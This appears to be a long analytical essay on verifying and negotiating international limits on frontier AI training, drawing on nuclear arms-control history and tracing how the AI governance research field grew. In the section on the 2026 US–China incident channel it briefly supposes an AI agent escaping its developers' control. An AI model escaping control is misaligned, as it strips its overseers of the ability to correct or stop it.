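Sastry and colleagues suggest testing such methods on a small scale first, and mention a nuclear precedent. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure an underground nuclear explosion at its test site. The experiment showed that instruments could measure such explosions well enough to help check compliance with a treaty.

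To test AI inspections, a government could rent part of a busy commercial data centre and give a team of experts several thousand chips there. In some months the team would disguise a forbidden training run as customers' work, and in others it would do nothing forbidden. Inspectors would use the network devices, sensors and repeated training that Baker and colleagues describe. They would have one month to decide whether a forbidden run had taken place, the same time the IAEA allows for detecting the diversion of separated plutonium. Another team would try to steal the developer's secrets through the inspectors' equipment.

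If the inspectors caught 29 hidden runs in a row, that would be good evidence, at the usual 95% confidence level, that they catch at least nine in ten. They would also have to raise very few false alarms in the honest months, because governments would soon ignore inspectors who kept accusing innocent companies. At $2 an hour per chip, 29 month-long runs on 3,600 chips would cost about $150 million in computing, which is small compared with the billions that Belfield expects a single frontier run to cost.

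Finding hidden sites needs a separate trial. The government could let a team buy 3,600 chips through ordinary dealers and install them anywhere, then see whether officials could find them from sales records, electricity use and tips. Inspectors in Iraq failed to find hidden sites, and this is probably the harder trial to pass.

If inspectors passed both trials, it would be very hard to argue that nobody can verify limits on large training runs. If they caught 32,000 chips but regularly missed 3,600, a treaty could still work for a year or two before better training methods made it ineffective. If they did well in the data centre but could not find the hidden chips, counting chips would reassure only countries that already trusted each other not to hide any.

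## Would rival states agree, and keep the agreement?

Even a perfect method of counting chips would be useless if the United States and China refused to let inspectors in. In 1946 the United States, the only country with the atomic bomb, offered to hand the technology over to an international authority, but the negotiations failed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies those negotiations for lessons about later technologies, including AI.

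### The plans of 1946

In 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating. They did not, but within months of Hiroshima, top American officials were considering international control. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, had taken a hard line with the Soviets, but he accepted a plan for shared control once he realised the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a UN commission on the subject.

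The most detailed American plan was the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which Oppenheimer and other consultants prepared for the State Department. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and refineries and do all the work that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still run power stations on fuel that the authority had treated to make it useless for weapons. (Scientists later learned that no treatment can do this.) The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if the scheme collapsed, no country would have far more of them than its rivals.

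According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. President Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present it to the UN, largely because Congress liked him. Baruch made the plan tougher. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a very different plan.

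| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines and refineries | The authority owns and runs them | Private companies run them, under the authority's supervision | Not a priority |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up at the end of a series of stages | The same, but the stages begin with a survey of Soviet resources | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty's start |
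| Cheating | Openness should expose it | Swift punishment, possibly by atomic attack, with no veto in the Security Council | Each country punishes offenders under its own laws, and the veto remains |

Each government wanted the other to take the first big risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium deposits before the United States gave up anything important. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two cards to play, the state of their research and their uranium supply, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Gromyko's plan put the risk on the Americans, who would lose their bombs while the Soviets could keep working on one in secret.

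The commission voted on Baruch's plan in December 1946. Ten members supported it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by mid-1946 the American government had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating only for propaganda. Soviet officials also wanted propaganda, and any information they could get about the American programme.

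### Why the negotiations failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes for the plan to fail, so better policymaking would probably not have saved it.

The order of the stages was one difficulty. An AI agreement could have the same problem if, for example, China had to list all its data centres first and the United States could then quit after receiving the list. The two sides could instead exchange their lists simultaneously in ten equal batches. If one side quit after the third exchange, the other would have revealed only three tenths of its sites and would have received three batches in return.

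A harder problem is that inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may endanger the other. Suppose the United States would have disarmed only if inspectors could visit at least 60% of Soviet industrial sites, while Stalin feared that visits to more than 20% would show American bombers where to strike. No number of visits would satisfy both, however skilful the negotiators. The two sides would need a method that gives the same reassurance but reveals less. This is a good reason to work on devices that measure a data centre's computing without exposing its model weights, even before any government has agreed to use them.

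Neither the Soviet nor the American government much wanted a deal. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, did not want foreign inspectors in his country and thought he could catch up. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the project. American officials wanted the bomb to deter the large Soviet army in Europe, and many expected to keep their monopoly for years. In one war plan, they assumed it would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. A government that overestimates its lead has little reason to bargain, and it may change its mind only after it has less to offer.

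Baruch also spent much of his effort trying to abolish the Security Council veto. Critics, including Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann, pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could act without the Council's permission. By then Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto was essential, so he could not easily compromise.

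This account weakens the warning against unfair plans that, according to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues draw from the Baruch Plan of 1946. The Soviets did complain that the plan was unfair, and *Pravda* asked why the United States could keep making bombs during most of the process. But Stalin would probably have refused a fairer plan too. Fairness may be necessary for an AI agreement, but the Baruch Plan does not show that it would be enough.

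When diplomacy failed, several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, called for threatening war. But the United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where many of the targets were, and the Soviet army could have occupied much of Europe in response. People who expect states to sabotage each other's AI projects can cite this episode as evidence of the temptation, but it is also evidence that a state may hold back when it cannot find the targets or fears a wider war.

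### How much can one case prove?

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch Plan is a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the result. They also had much less historical work to draw on for the Soviet side than for the American one. They therefore advise readers to focus on how people behaved along the way rather than treat the outcome as the main evidence. The plan's failure is a poor reason to conclude that an AI treaty will fail. Byrnes's change of mind is more useful, because it shows how a hardliner came to favour cooperation.

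They do suggest some very different circumstances in which the plan might have worked:

- The Soviet Union accepts a junior position, perhaps because Stalin dies in 1945.
- The two countries have fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia.
- They are equally strong, in both conventional and nuclear weapons, so that each can give up the same things.
- Their leaders care much more about the distant future, or are much more afraid of an arms race.
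- The United States stops the Soviet programme by force.

The third condition is closer to being met for AI now than it was for nuclear weapons in 1946. American and Chinese developers are probably only months apart, whereas only one side had a bomb when Baruch presented his plan. A limit on the size of training runs would at least require both sides to give up the same kind of thing. It would still favor one side if, say, Chinese developers needed less compute to build an equally good model.

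The second condition looks less promising than Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021, when they described relations between the great powers as much less zero-sum than in the 1940s. Since then the United States has cut China off from its best AI chips.

### Why the superpowers agreed in 1968

Twenty-two years after Baruch's speech, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the agreement to the superpowers' ability to destroy each other. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until those powers share an understanding of what "AI stability" means and how restraint would benefit them all.

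The dates fit this explanation. Serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, which describes a tacit partnership between the superpowers. By then both had large arsenals, and they had come close to war over Cuba in 1962. But China had also tested a bomb in 1964, and more countries seemed likely to follow. Moscow especially feared a West German bomb, and the talks became easier after Washington dropped a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet, which the Soviets thought would bring West Germany too close to the weapons. Mutual vulnerability may have been necessary, but a shared fear of other countries getting the bomb probably did as much to bring about this treaty.

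The treaty also required very little of the two governments that shaped it. They kept their weapons and did not formally limit their own strategic forces until 1972. The history therefore supports an agreement in which the United States and China keep dangerous AI from others more than one in which they restrain themselves. For example, they might both agree to stop their companies from publishing the weights of models that could help terrorists make a biological weapon, which would not require either to let the other see its best model.

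Even the easier kind of agreement took a long time to become effective. France and China, which already had the bomb, at first refused to join the NPT, as did several countries with active weapons programmes. The same essay compares the treaty in its early years to "a white picket fence". It was also due to last only 25 years, but its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. A weak AI treaty could similarly become stronger over time, but the makers of the NPT had decades to improve it, and frontier AI changes too quickly for anyone to count on having that long.

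### What happened when states broke their promises

Wasil and colleagues, who examined the Soviet biological programme, also studied four other security agreements. For each, they asked what it was for, what powers its institutions had, who made decisions, and how a breach was handled.

| Agreement and purpose | Powers and decisions | Breach or dispute | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards: keep nuclear material in peaceful use | Inspectors report to a 35-member Board, which can go to the Security Council | Iran's secret programme, which an opposition group exposed in 2002 | UN sanctions, then a deal in 2015, which the United States left in 2018 |
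| START treaties: limit American and Russian nuclear forces | Each side inspects the other; a joint commission decides by consensus | Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended New START in February 2023 | The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas; both sides said they would keep to the limits |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: eliminate chemical weapons | Inspectors answer to a 41-member council, which usually decides by two-thirds | Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013 | Syria lost some membership rights in 2021; Russia protected it in the Security Council |
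| Wassenaar Arrangement: coordinate exports of arms and dual-use goods | Members agree on lists by consensus; there are no inspectors | Russia obstructed updates to the lists | Other members imposed controls of their own; they had no procedure for expelling Russia |
| Biological Weapons Convention: ban biological weapons | Members consult one another; there are no inspectors | The Soviet programme | Defectors exposed it |

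Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement is difficult but put verification first, while their cases suggest that enforcement is at least as hard as verification. Of those cases, only the Soviet biological programme stayed hidden for most of the time it ran. Russia suspended New START openly, and investigators established that Syria had used chemical weapons, but the other members could not make either government comply.

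The cases cover one prominent breach or dispute for each agreement, so they cannot show how often states keep their promises. Successes attract less attention when they happen quietly, as when, for instance, the joint commission under the first START treaty settled a number of disputes.

The Iranian case also shows that the inspected country is not always the first to leave an agreement. When the United States left the 2015 deal, IAEA reports indicated that Iran was complying. Iran continued to comply for a while, then gradually stopped. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask whether the next American president would keep an AI agreement, which inspections cannot determine.

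An agreement can also collapse over something unrelated. Putin gave Western support for Ukraine, not a dispute about warheads, as his main reason for suspending New START. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an agreement on AI between the US and China could borrow from START, and note that having only two members avoids the deadlocks of a larger group. But a crisis over Taiwan could suddenly end it. A wider agreement might survive such a crisis, since other members would still have reasons to stay.

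### North Korea's way out

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. The inspectors' samples suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to see two waste sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it was leaving the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before the three-month notice period ended.

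In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal broke down in 2002, after American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, claiming that only one day of its earlier notice period for withdrawal remained. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006.

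The inspectors' measurements exposed the false declaration more than a decade before the test. Other governments used that time to negotiate, and the 1994 deal held back plutonium production for eight years, but they could not prevent a determined state from leaving and building a bomb.

An AI agreement would give members much less time to respond to a withdrawal than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Almost four years passed between North Korea's withdrawal from that treaty and its first nuclear test, whereas a large AI training run may take about 90 days. If an AI treaty also required three months' notice, a country with enough chips could announce its withdrawal, start the run the same day and finish it as the notice expired. A treaty could reduce this risk by setting a much longer notice period and requiring exporters to stop selling chips to a country as soon as it gave notice.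 It could also require members to keep their largest data centres under joint monitoring until the notice expired. A country that had decided to cheat might ignore these rules, but the other members would at least know immediately that it had broken them.

### Does agreement need a shock?

Several of the scholars Hatz reviewed point out that AI has had nothing like Hiroshima to produce agreement about the danger. Zaidi and Dafoe think radical proposals are taken seriously when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel that international politics is in crisis. In 1945, atomic bombs had just destroyed two cities and a world war had just ended.

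But a serious hearing is much less than an agreement. Hiroshima led within a year to the Baruch Plan, which failed. The superpowers signed the NPT in 1968, 23 years after the last use of an atomic bomb in war. So a shock as large as Hiroshima was not enough to produce an agreement, and states later reached one without another shock of that size just beforehand. The Cuban missile crisis may have been a smaller shock. It led within a year to a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

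Chernobyl is a better precedent for an AI accident. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and Soviet officials did not tell their neighbours until Swedish instruments had picked up the radiation. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a convention requiring countries to warn each other of nuclear accidents that might affect them. The Soviet Union signed the convention, which was easy to accept because it did not restrict any country's nuclear programme and the accident had shown why countries needed it.

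The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 was the kind of accident researchers had long warned about, but it was much less frightening than a ruined city or a radioactive cloud. Within three months, Finland and Norway had launched their appeal for control of frontier models, the United States and China had announced talks, and American companies had signed an accord at the White House. The timing suggests that the attack helped prompt these steps, though it was not the only pressure on governments. In September, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for AI development to slow down, according to the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV's *Secretarul ONU*. Altman and Amodei also addressed the UN Security Council that month.

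None of these responses legally restricts a frontier developer. This is consistent with the claim that binding agreements need a bigger shock, but equally consistent with a more pessimistic reading of 1946, in which rivals who distrust each other will not restrain themselves even after a catastrophe. A more serious accident might help to distinguish the two explanations. The Chernobyl pattern would gain support if a binding duty to report AI accidents quickly followed, and the pessimistic reading would if governments raced harder instead.

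### The talks in early December 2026

Much of the recent diplomacy has produced requests and promises:

| Date in 2026 | Development | Legal force | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | The Finnish and Norwegian appeal | None | An international agency, but only weakly, because neither the United States nor China had signed at the launch |
| 25 September | The United States and China announce an AI dialogue and a channel for discussing incidents | A political commitment | Direct dealings between rivals, which supporters of deterrence also want |
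| 29 September | The White House accord with leading American AI companies | Voluntary | Self-regulation; it is a setback for people who want licensing |
| 23 November | The Bridgetown Call to Action, from a summit in Barbados | None | Sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries |
| 23 November | UN Secretary-General António Guterres asks for a global framework within a year | None; a request to member states | An agency or some other form of independent oversight |

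The American–Chinese dialogue is the most important of these because it includes the two countries whose consent matters most. Its incident channel resembles the link that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis, and could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. The channel requires no inspections, so it is little evidence of whether either country would accept them.

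The White House accord concerns American companies at home and, according to the Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, focuses mainly on self-regulation. American officials may have preferred self-regulation because it was quick and needed no new law. But a foreign government has little reason to restrain its own developers in return for promises that American companies can drop.

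Guterres made his request in Bridgetown, at the close of a special summit on AI safety. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants shared ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. This is a sensible start, because countries can compare test results without handing over a model's weights.

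Participants in the summit also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country access to a basic level of computing power. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said each country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. The proposal resembles "Atoms for Peace". But the pools would need money and chips, and the Call to Action only urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more.

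A year is enough time to write principles but probably too short to negotiate a treaty with inspections. The NPT took about three years to negotiate, even though the superpowers agreed on its main purpose and the IAEA already existed. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to get the framework written. Știrile ProTV adds that competition between the United States and China could make international rules difficult, and that American regulators do not seem inclined to act.

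Governments' next opportunities are a UN General Assembly meeting on 15 December and the 2027 session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum the Assembly created in 2025. Governments can use the Global Dialogue to learn what others would accept, but it cannot bind them.

### What would count as a real test?

A framework that many countries sign would prove little if the United States and China stayed out, or if it asked them only for things they already do. The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members and still has no inspectors. More telling evidence would come from one of the two doing something costly because it had promised to:

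- One government uses the incident channel to report an embarrassing accident that it could have hidden. This would be good evidence for a duty to report, though not yet for inspections.
- Each lets the other's experts test inspection devices in a working data centre. This would be a serious reason to believe in an agency, because it would show that both had found a level of openness they could live with.
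- Both limit their largest training runs and keep to the limit during a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan. New START failed this kind of test when Russia suspended it over Ukraine.

Guterres's deadline falls in late November 2027. If by then the two governments have agreed on tests or accident reports but refused all inspections, people who favour norms and domestic regulation will have the better case. If the governments have instead agreed to keep powerful models from others while leaving their own developers unrestricted, they will have repeated the bargain of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

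## How the comparisons have shaped AI governance as an academic field

Many of the proposals for inspecting and limiting AI come from a young research field with only a few founding institutions. Critics say that comparisons with nuclear weapons pushed this field towards extreme risks and great-power rivalry, and away from jobs, civil rights and poorer countries. Defenders say the comparisons brought badly needed expertise and attention to AI. Both causal claims are hard to test because the people who chose the comparisons also chose the research topics.

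### Who built the field and who paid for it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's long-term future. Dafoe wrote his 2018 agenda there as head of its Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which became an independent nonprofit in 2021. The agenda's acknowledgements show how small the early network was. Dafoe thanks Katja Grace, who had studied Szilard, Cullen O'Keefe, who later proposed Chips for Peace, and Robert Trager, who later proposed certifying countries. He also thanks Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded much of the field.

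The table draws mainly on an inventory of institutions by Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*.

| Institution | Founded | Main source of money | Work and later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2005 | Open Philanthropy, Elon Musk and others; about £1 million a year before 2018 | Long-term risks to humanity; closed in April 2024 |
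| Ada Lovelace Institute, London | 2018 | Nuffield Foundation; £5 million over five years | Data and AI ethics, and public deliberation |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | 2019 | Open Philanthropy; $55 million over five years | AI and national security; more than $100 million in total by 2025 |
| UK AI Safety Institute | 2023 | British government; £100 million | Tests frontier models; became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 |
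| US AI Safety Institute | 2023 | American government; $10 million | Became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |

CSET's founding grant was roughly eight times the size of the Ada Lovelace Institute's. This fits the critics' view that security attracted more money than ethics, but two grants from different donors cannot show how money was divided across the field.

FHI closed after Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from raising money in 2020 and declined to renew staff contracts in 2023. The institute blamed administrative friction, and Wallsten notes that some accounts also mention controversies about its director. GovAI had already left, so the closure did not end the governance work.

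*A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a dataset that one person compiled and posted on the forum LessWrong, gives broader funding figures. Governance grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, but they peaked in 2019, when CSET, a national security centre, got its $55 million. That was more than the recorded total for the other five years, about $34 million.

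The field now depends less on a single donor. According to the same dataset, government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, and Britain's institute accounts for $159 million of the roughly $764 million in itemised grants. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, also funds work on preventing pandemics. A donor concerned about both pandemics and AI is likely to support people who compare them, regardless of how persuasive the comparisons are.

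### Nuclear history as a method and a syllabus

Historical case studies are an established method in the field. In *Advanced AI governance*, Maas groups them by whether they examine how a technology spread, how society reacted, how people tried to start governing it, or how well the rules worked. He also says that much of the field's important work is unpublished. This makes the work hard for outsiders to check and gives an advantage to people who already know the researchers.

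Nuclear history most clearly influenced an argument about the field itself in Dafoe's 2020 essay. He contrasts a "product model", in which funders pay for written answers to specific questions, with a "field building model", in which most of the benefit comes from training researchers and giving them contacts and prestige. He cites the negotiations of 1945–46 to support placing about 80% of the value of AI governance research in the second category, but the figure is a personal estimate with no data behind it. Field-building is also the largest category in the LessWrong dataset, at $326 million, but this total includes government programmes, and donors were already paying for such work before 2020.

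Researchers also learned from nuclear history how to think about unlikely events. Dafoe, in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, a set of slides from about 2019, quotes Leo Szilard on a disagreement with Enrico Fermi in 1939. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative thing was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. The story is persuasive partly because Szilard was right, and cases where people prepared for a 10% danger that never arrived are much less likely to be cited.

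The same slides list job losses, privacy, fairness and accountability among the political challenges of AI. But of the eleven pieces of research Dafoe presents, one is about the control of nuclear technology and none is mainly about jobs or algorithmic fairness. The closest is the "windfall clause", under which companies would promise to share extremely large profits with everyone.

Newcomers often meet these cases in training courses. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* collects readings on early attempts to control nuclear weapons, the tools of nonproliferation and the record of arms control, as well as on environmental agreements and armies' adoption of electricity. In one extract, Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who writes about military technology, asks why European armies did not use poison gas on each other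 in the Second World War but did bomb each other's cities. He thinks this is largely because "no gas" is a simple rule, while a limit on bombing leaves room for argument about which targets are allowed.

This extract gives students a reason to doubt that a weapons ban would work for AI, and Wallsten quotes Scharre's later remark that "'no AI' lacks the clarity of 'no gas.'" The compilation also lists ways AI differs from nuclear technology. Students therefore learn the comparison together with objections to it, but those who read nothing else would not learn how governments regulate dangerous products or unsafe workplaces.

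### Races, extinction and metaphors

*Mainframes* (2020), a study by Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at CSET, suggests that talk of an AI arms race was not taking over the public debate. They examined more than 4,000 English-language articles from a seven-year period. The number of articles that described AI as a competition grew, but their share of all articles about AI fell. The study came out before the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 and before ChatGPT, so the share may have risen since. It also cannot show how scholars choose their topics.

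The best-known comparison is a one-sentence statement that Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. It calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. The statement compares only how much attention the dangers deserve and does not recommend inspectors, licences or a treaty, so people who disagreed about those measures could sign it.

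The dates only partly support crediting the statement with persuading governments to act, as its supporters may do. Britain announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, a month before the statement, so the statement cannot have caused that decision. It may have contributed to Britain's decision to hold an AI safety summit, which was announced shortly afterwards, in June. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a plausible cause of both decisions.

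Maas's review *AI Is Like…* (2023) collects 55 analogies for AI and describes how analogies can affect a technology at several stages, from invention and academic study to new laws and court rulings. According to Wallsten's summary of the review, comparisons with nuclear weapons, biotechnology, cyberspace and aviation can mislead if they carry assumptions about governance that do not fit AI.

Maas's examples from internet law show that the choice of analogy can change a legal outcome. A judge who thinks of an email as a sealed letter will probably give it more protection than one who thinks of it as a postcard. It is much harder to show that an analogy influenced researchers, because judges have to publish their reasons, while researchers rarely explain why they chose one topic over another.

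### A RAND for AI

Wallsten is an economist who heads the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. In March 2026 he proposed a research body modelled on the RAND Corporation's role in nuclear strategy. He denies that AI is comparable to nuclear weapons, but wants to copy the way RAND dealt with a new problem. Over about fifteen years, researchers at RAND and elsewhere developed ideas such as second-strike capability (the ability to hit back after a surprise attack), which gave governments a common language. Wallsten thinks AI governance has no such language, and counts at least four meanings of "AI safety" alone.

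The new body would have about fourteen resident scholars and cost $12 million a year. It would need no access to companies' models, because it would study the incentives of companies and states. AI developers could pay for it with a $250 million endowment that they could never take back, and they would get no seats on its board. The annual budget would be 4.8% of the endowment, about the share that American universities typically spend from theirs each year.

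Wallsten acknowledges that RAND's analysts assumed people behave rationally, which contributed to serious mistakes in Vietnam, and that they had great influence with no democratic oversight. Their theories also suited two rivals who could roughly see each other's weapons, whereas AI involves dozens of states and thousands of companies. Nuclear strategists at least agreed that they were trying to make a catastrophic war less likely. Wallsten sees no equivalent aim in AI governance, and warns that without one, clever people may spend years on questions that do not matter.

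The endowment solves only part of the problem of independence. Wallsten points out that founders have the most influence when they set an institution up. Companies that could not withdraw their money could still help choose the first board and the wording of its mandate. He also proposes, as a useful safeguard, that the founders redesign or abandon the body if after five years it has not informed any policy decision, regulation or company's governance.

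Wallsten leaves discrimination, deepfakes and medical AI to existing laws, arguing that governments already have the tools to deal with them. Critics of the security framing could cite this as an example of their complaint, since strategists would get an endowment and people working on discrimination would not. Wallsten could answer that the strategists are the ones who lack basic concepts. That division of work is reasonable, but only if research on discrimination and the other issues he sets aside is also funded.

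### What studies of the researchers found

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) study how people concerned about extreme risks from AI became a community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They conclude that these activities reinforce one another and that members who move into companies, universities and policy organisations carry the community's ideas with them. For example, a student might join a reading group, get career advice from the same network, and keep reading the forums after taking a job at an AI company.

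The study gives a convincing account of how the community maintains itself. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on it to warn about groupthink and heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and proposes requiring researchers to share their materials publicly. But Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately left parallel groups, such as researchers in AI ethics, for others to study. Without a comparison, readers can't tell from their work whether the safety community is unusually closed, since most academic fields have their own conferences, prizes and jargon.

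Lazar and Nelson (2023) made a more direct criticism in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a one-page editorial in *Science*. They wrote that the main technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate, and that companies were investing in it while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They called for a *sociotechnical* approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. The editorial is an argument, not an empirical study, and the cuts may have had another cause, since technology companies were laying off many kinds of staff. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a November 2023 meeting, which Lazar helped to organise, where safety researchers talked with specialists in fairness and accountability.

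Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how rarely safety and ethics researchers work together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Then they mapped who had written papers with whom, leaving out authors with only one paper.

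| Measure | Result | If labels were shuffled at random |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborations that stay within one group | 83.1% | Significantly lower |
| Safety and ethics authors linked by five steps or fewer | 16.9% of pairs | 21.5% of pairs |
| Shortest routes between the groups that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |

The first two rows are good evidence of a divide. Roytburg and Miller use the third to argue that contact between the groups depends on a few people, but shuffling the labels gives nearly the same result. Most of that dependence therefore reflects the whole network, in which a few people write papers with many others. About 51% of the authors in the analysis had a record that mixed terms from both fields, so the two groups are less separate than the headline figure suggests.

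Conference papers are a poor guide to AI governance in particular, because much of the field's work, including Dafoe's agenda, is published as institute reports. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers and included work from GovAI, FHI and RAND. Its analysis of titles and abstracts found that ethics researchers concentrate on injustice and harm that people already experience, while safety researchers try to anticipate what future systems could do. Both groups worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

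The choice of papers may explain some of the contrast. The ethics papers come from two conferences on ethics and fairness, while many of the safety papers come from organisations known for working on safety. Neither this study nor Roytburg and Miller's examined who cites whom or who uses nuclear comparisons, so although both show that the field is divided, they cannot show that the comparisons caused the division.

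### Did security crowd out everything else?

The strongest version of the charge concerns race. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that AI safety researchers do not consider racism against Black people, or discrimination in general, catastrophic enough to address, and that their ranking of harms has shaped the safety frameworks that frontier companies publish. Anthropic's 2023 policy fits this description because its safety levels did not cover discrimination. But a company can deal with discrimination in other documents, such as its rules for customers.

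*Whose Safety?* also relies on work by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the ideas behind AI safety to eugenics. Even if they are right about the history, the origins of an idea do not explain why a company left something out of a document in 2023. The priorities of the company's funders and staff are a more direct explanation, which researchers could test.

Other critics object to the word "safety". At the time of Britain's 2023 summit, Vice President Kamala Harris said that AI safety should cover threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, objected that her speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that defining AI safety as any work to reduce harm from AI conflicts with how people in the field think and talk about their work. This suggests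 that a broader official definition may not change much by itself.

The evidence on whose concerns the field represents is mixed. In a public opinion survey reported in Dafoe's slides, women, poorer people, and people with less education or no background in computer science were the most concerned about AI. Few people who fit that description have written research agendas. The review of publications attributed only 6% of AI governance research to the Global South, which suggests a serious imbalance. But rich countries dominate most academic research, including subjects that have nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

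Defenders of the security framing can reply that some work would probably not exist without it. Nuclear inspection specialists know a lot about checking a rival's facilities without learning its secrets, but they have little to offer on biased hiring software. Working outside universities may also have helped the field move faster. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions escaped academia's baggage but may have lost some of its strengths.

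Defenders also deny that attention to extreme risks distracts from other harms. In three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about it but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about foundations, which have to divide fixed budgets among projects.

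The security framing shaped only one branch of AI governance, and a separate line of work dealt with jobs and rights. The OECD's 2019 principles on AI draw on human rights and democratic values, and advise governments to prepare workers for changes in the labour market. The product-safety rules in the EU AI Act also cover software that employers use to hire or manage people. Neither started from the comparison with nuclear weapons, and the AI Act became binding law while an IAEA for AI was still a proposal.

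Roytburg and Miller think the split between safety and ethics has spread into policy. They say major international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias and fairness, and cite the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025. They overstate this, because that report has sections on bias, labour markets and the gap between rich and poor countries in AI research. Governments seem to have been more willing than researchers to cover safety and ethics in the same document.

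### What would show that the comparisons mattered

There is direct evidence that nuclear history influenced how some people wanted to build the field, because Dafoe and Wallsten say so when explaining their recommendations. Good evidence also shows that donors who prioritised extreme risks funded some of the field's most important institutions. This evidence does not establish that nuclear comparisons made researchers neglect other subjects.

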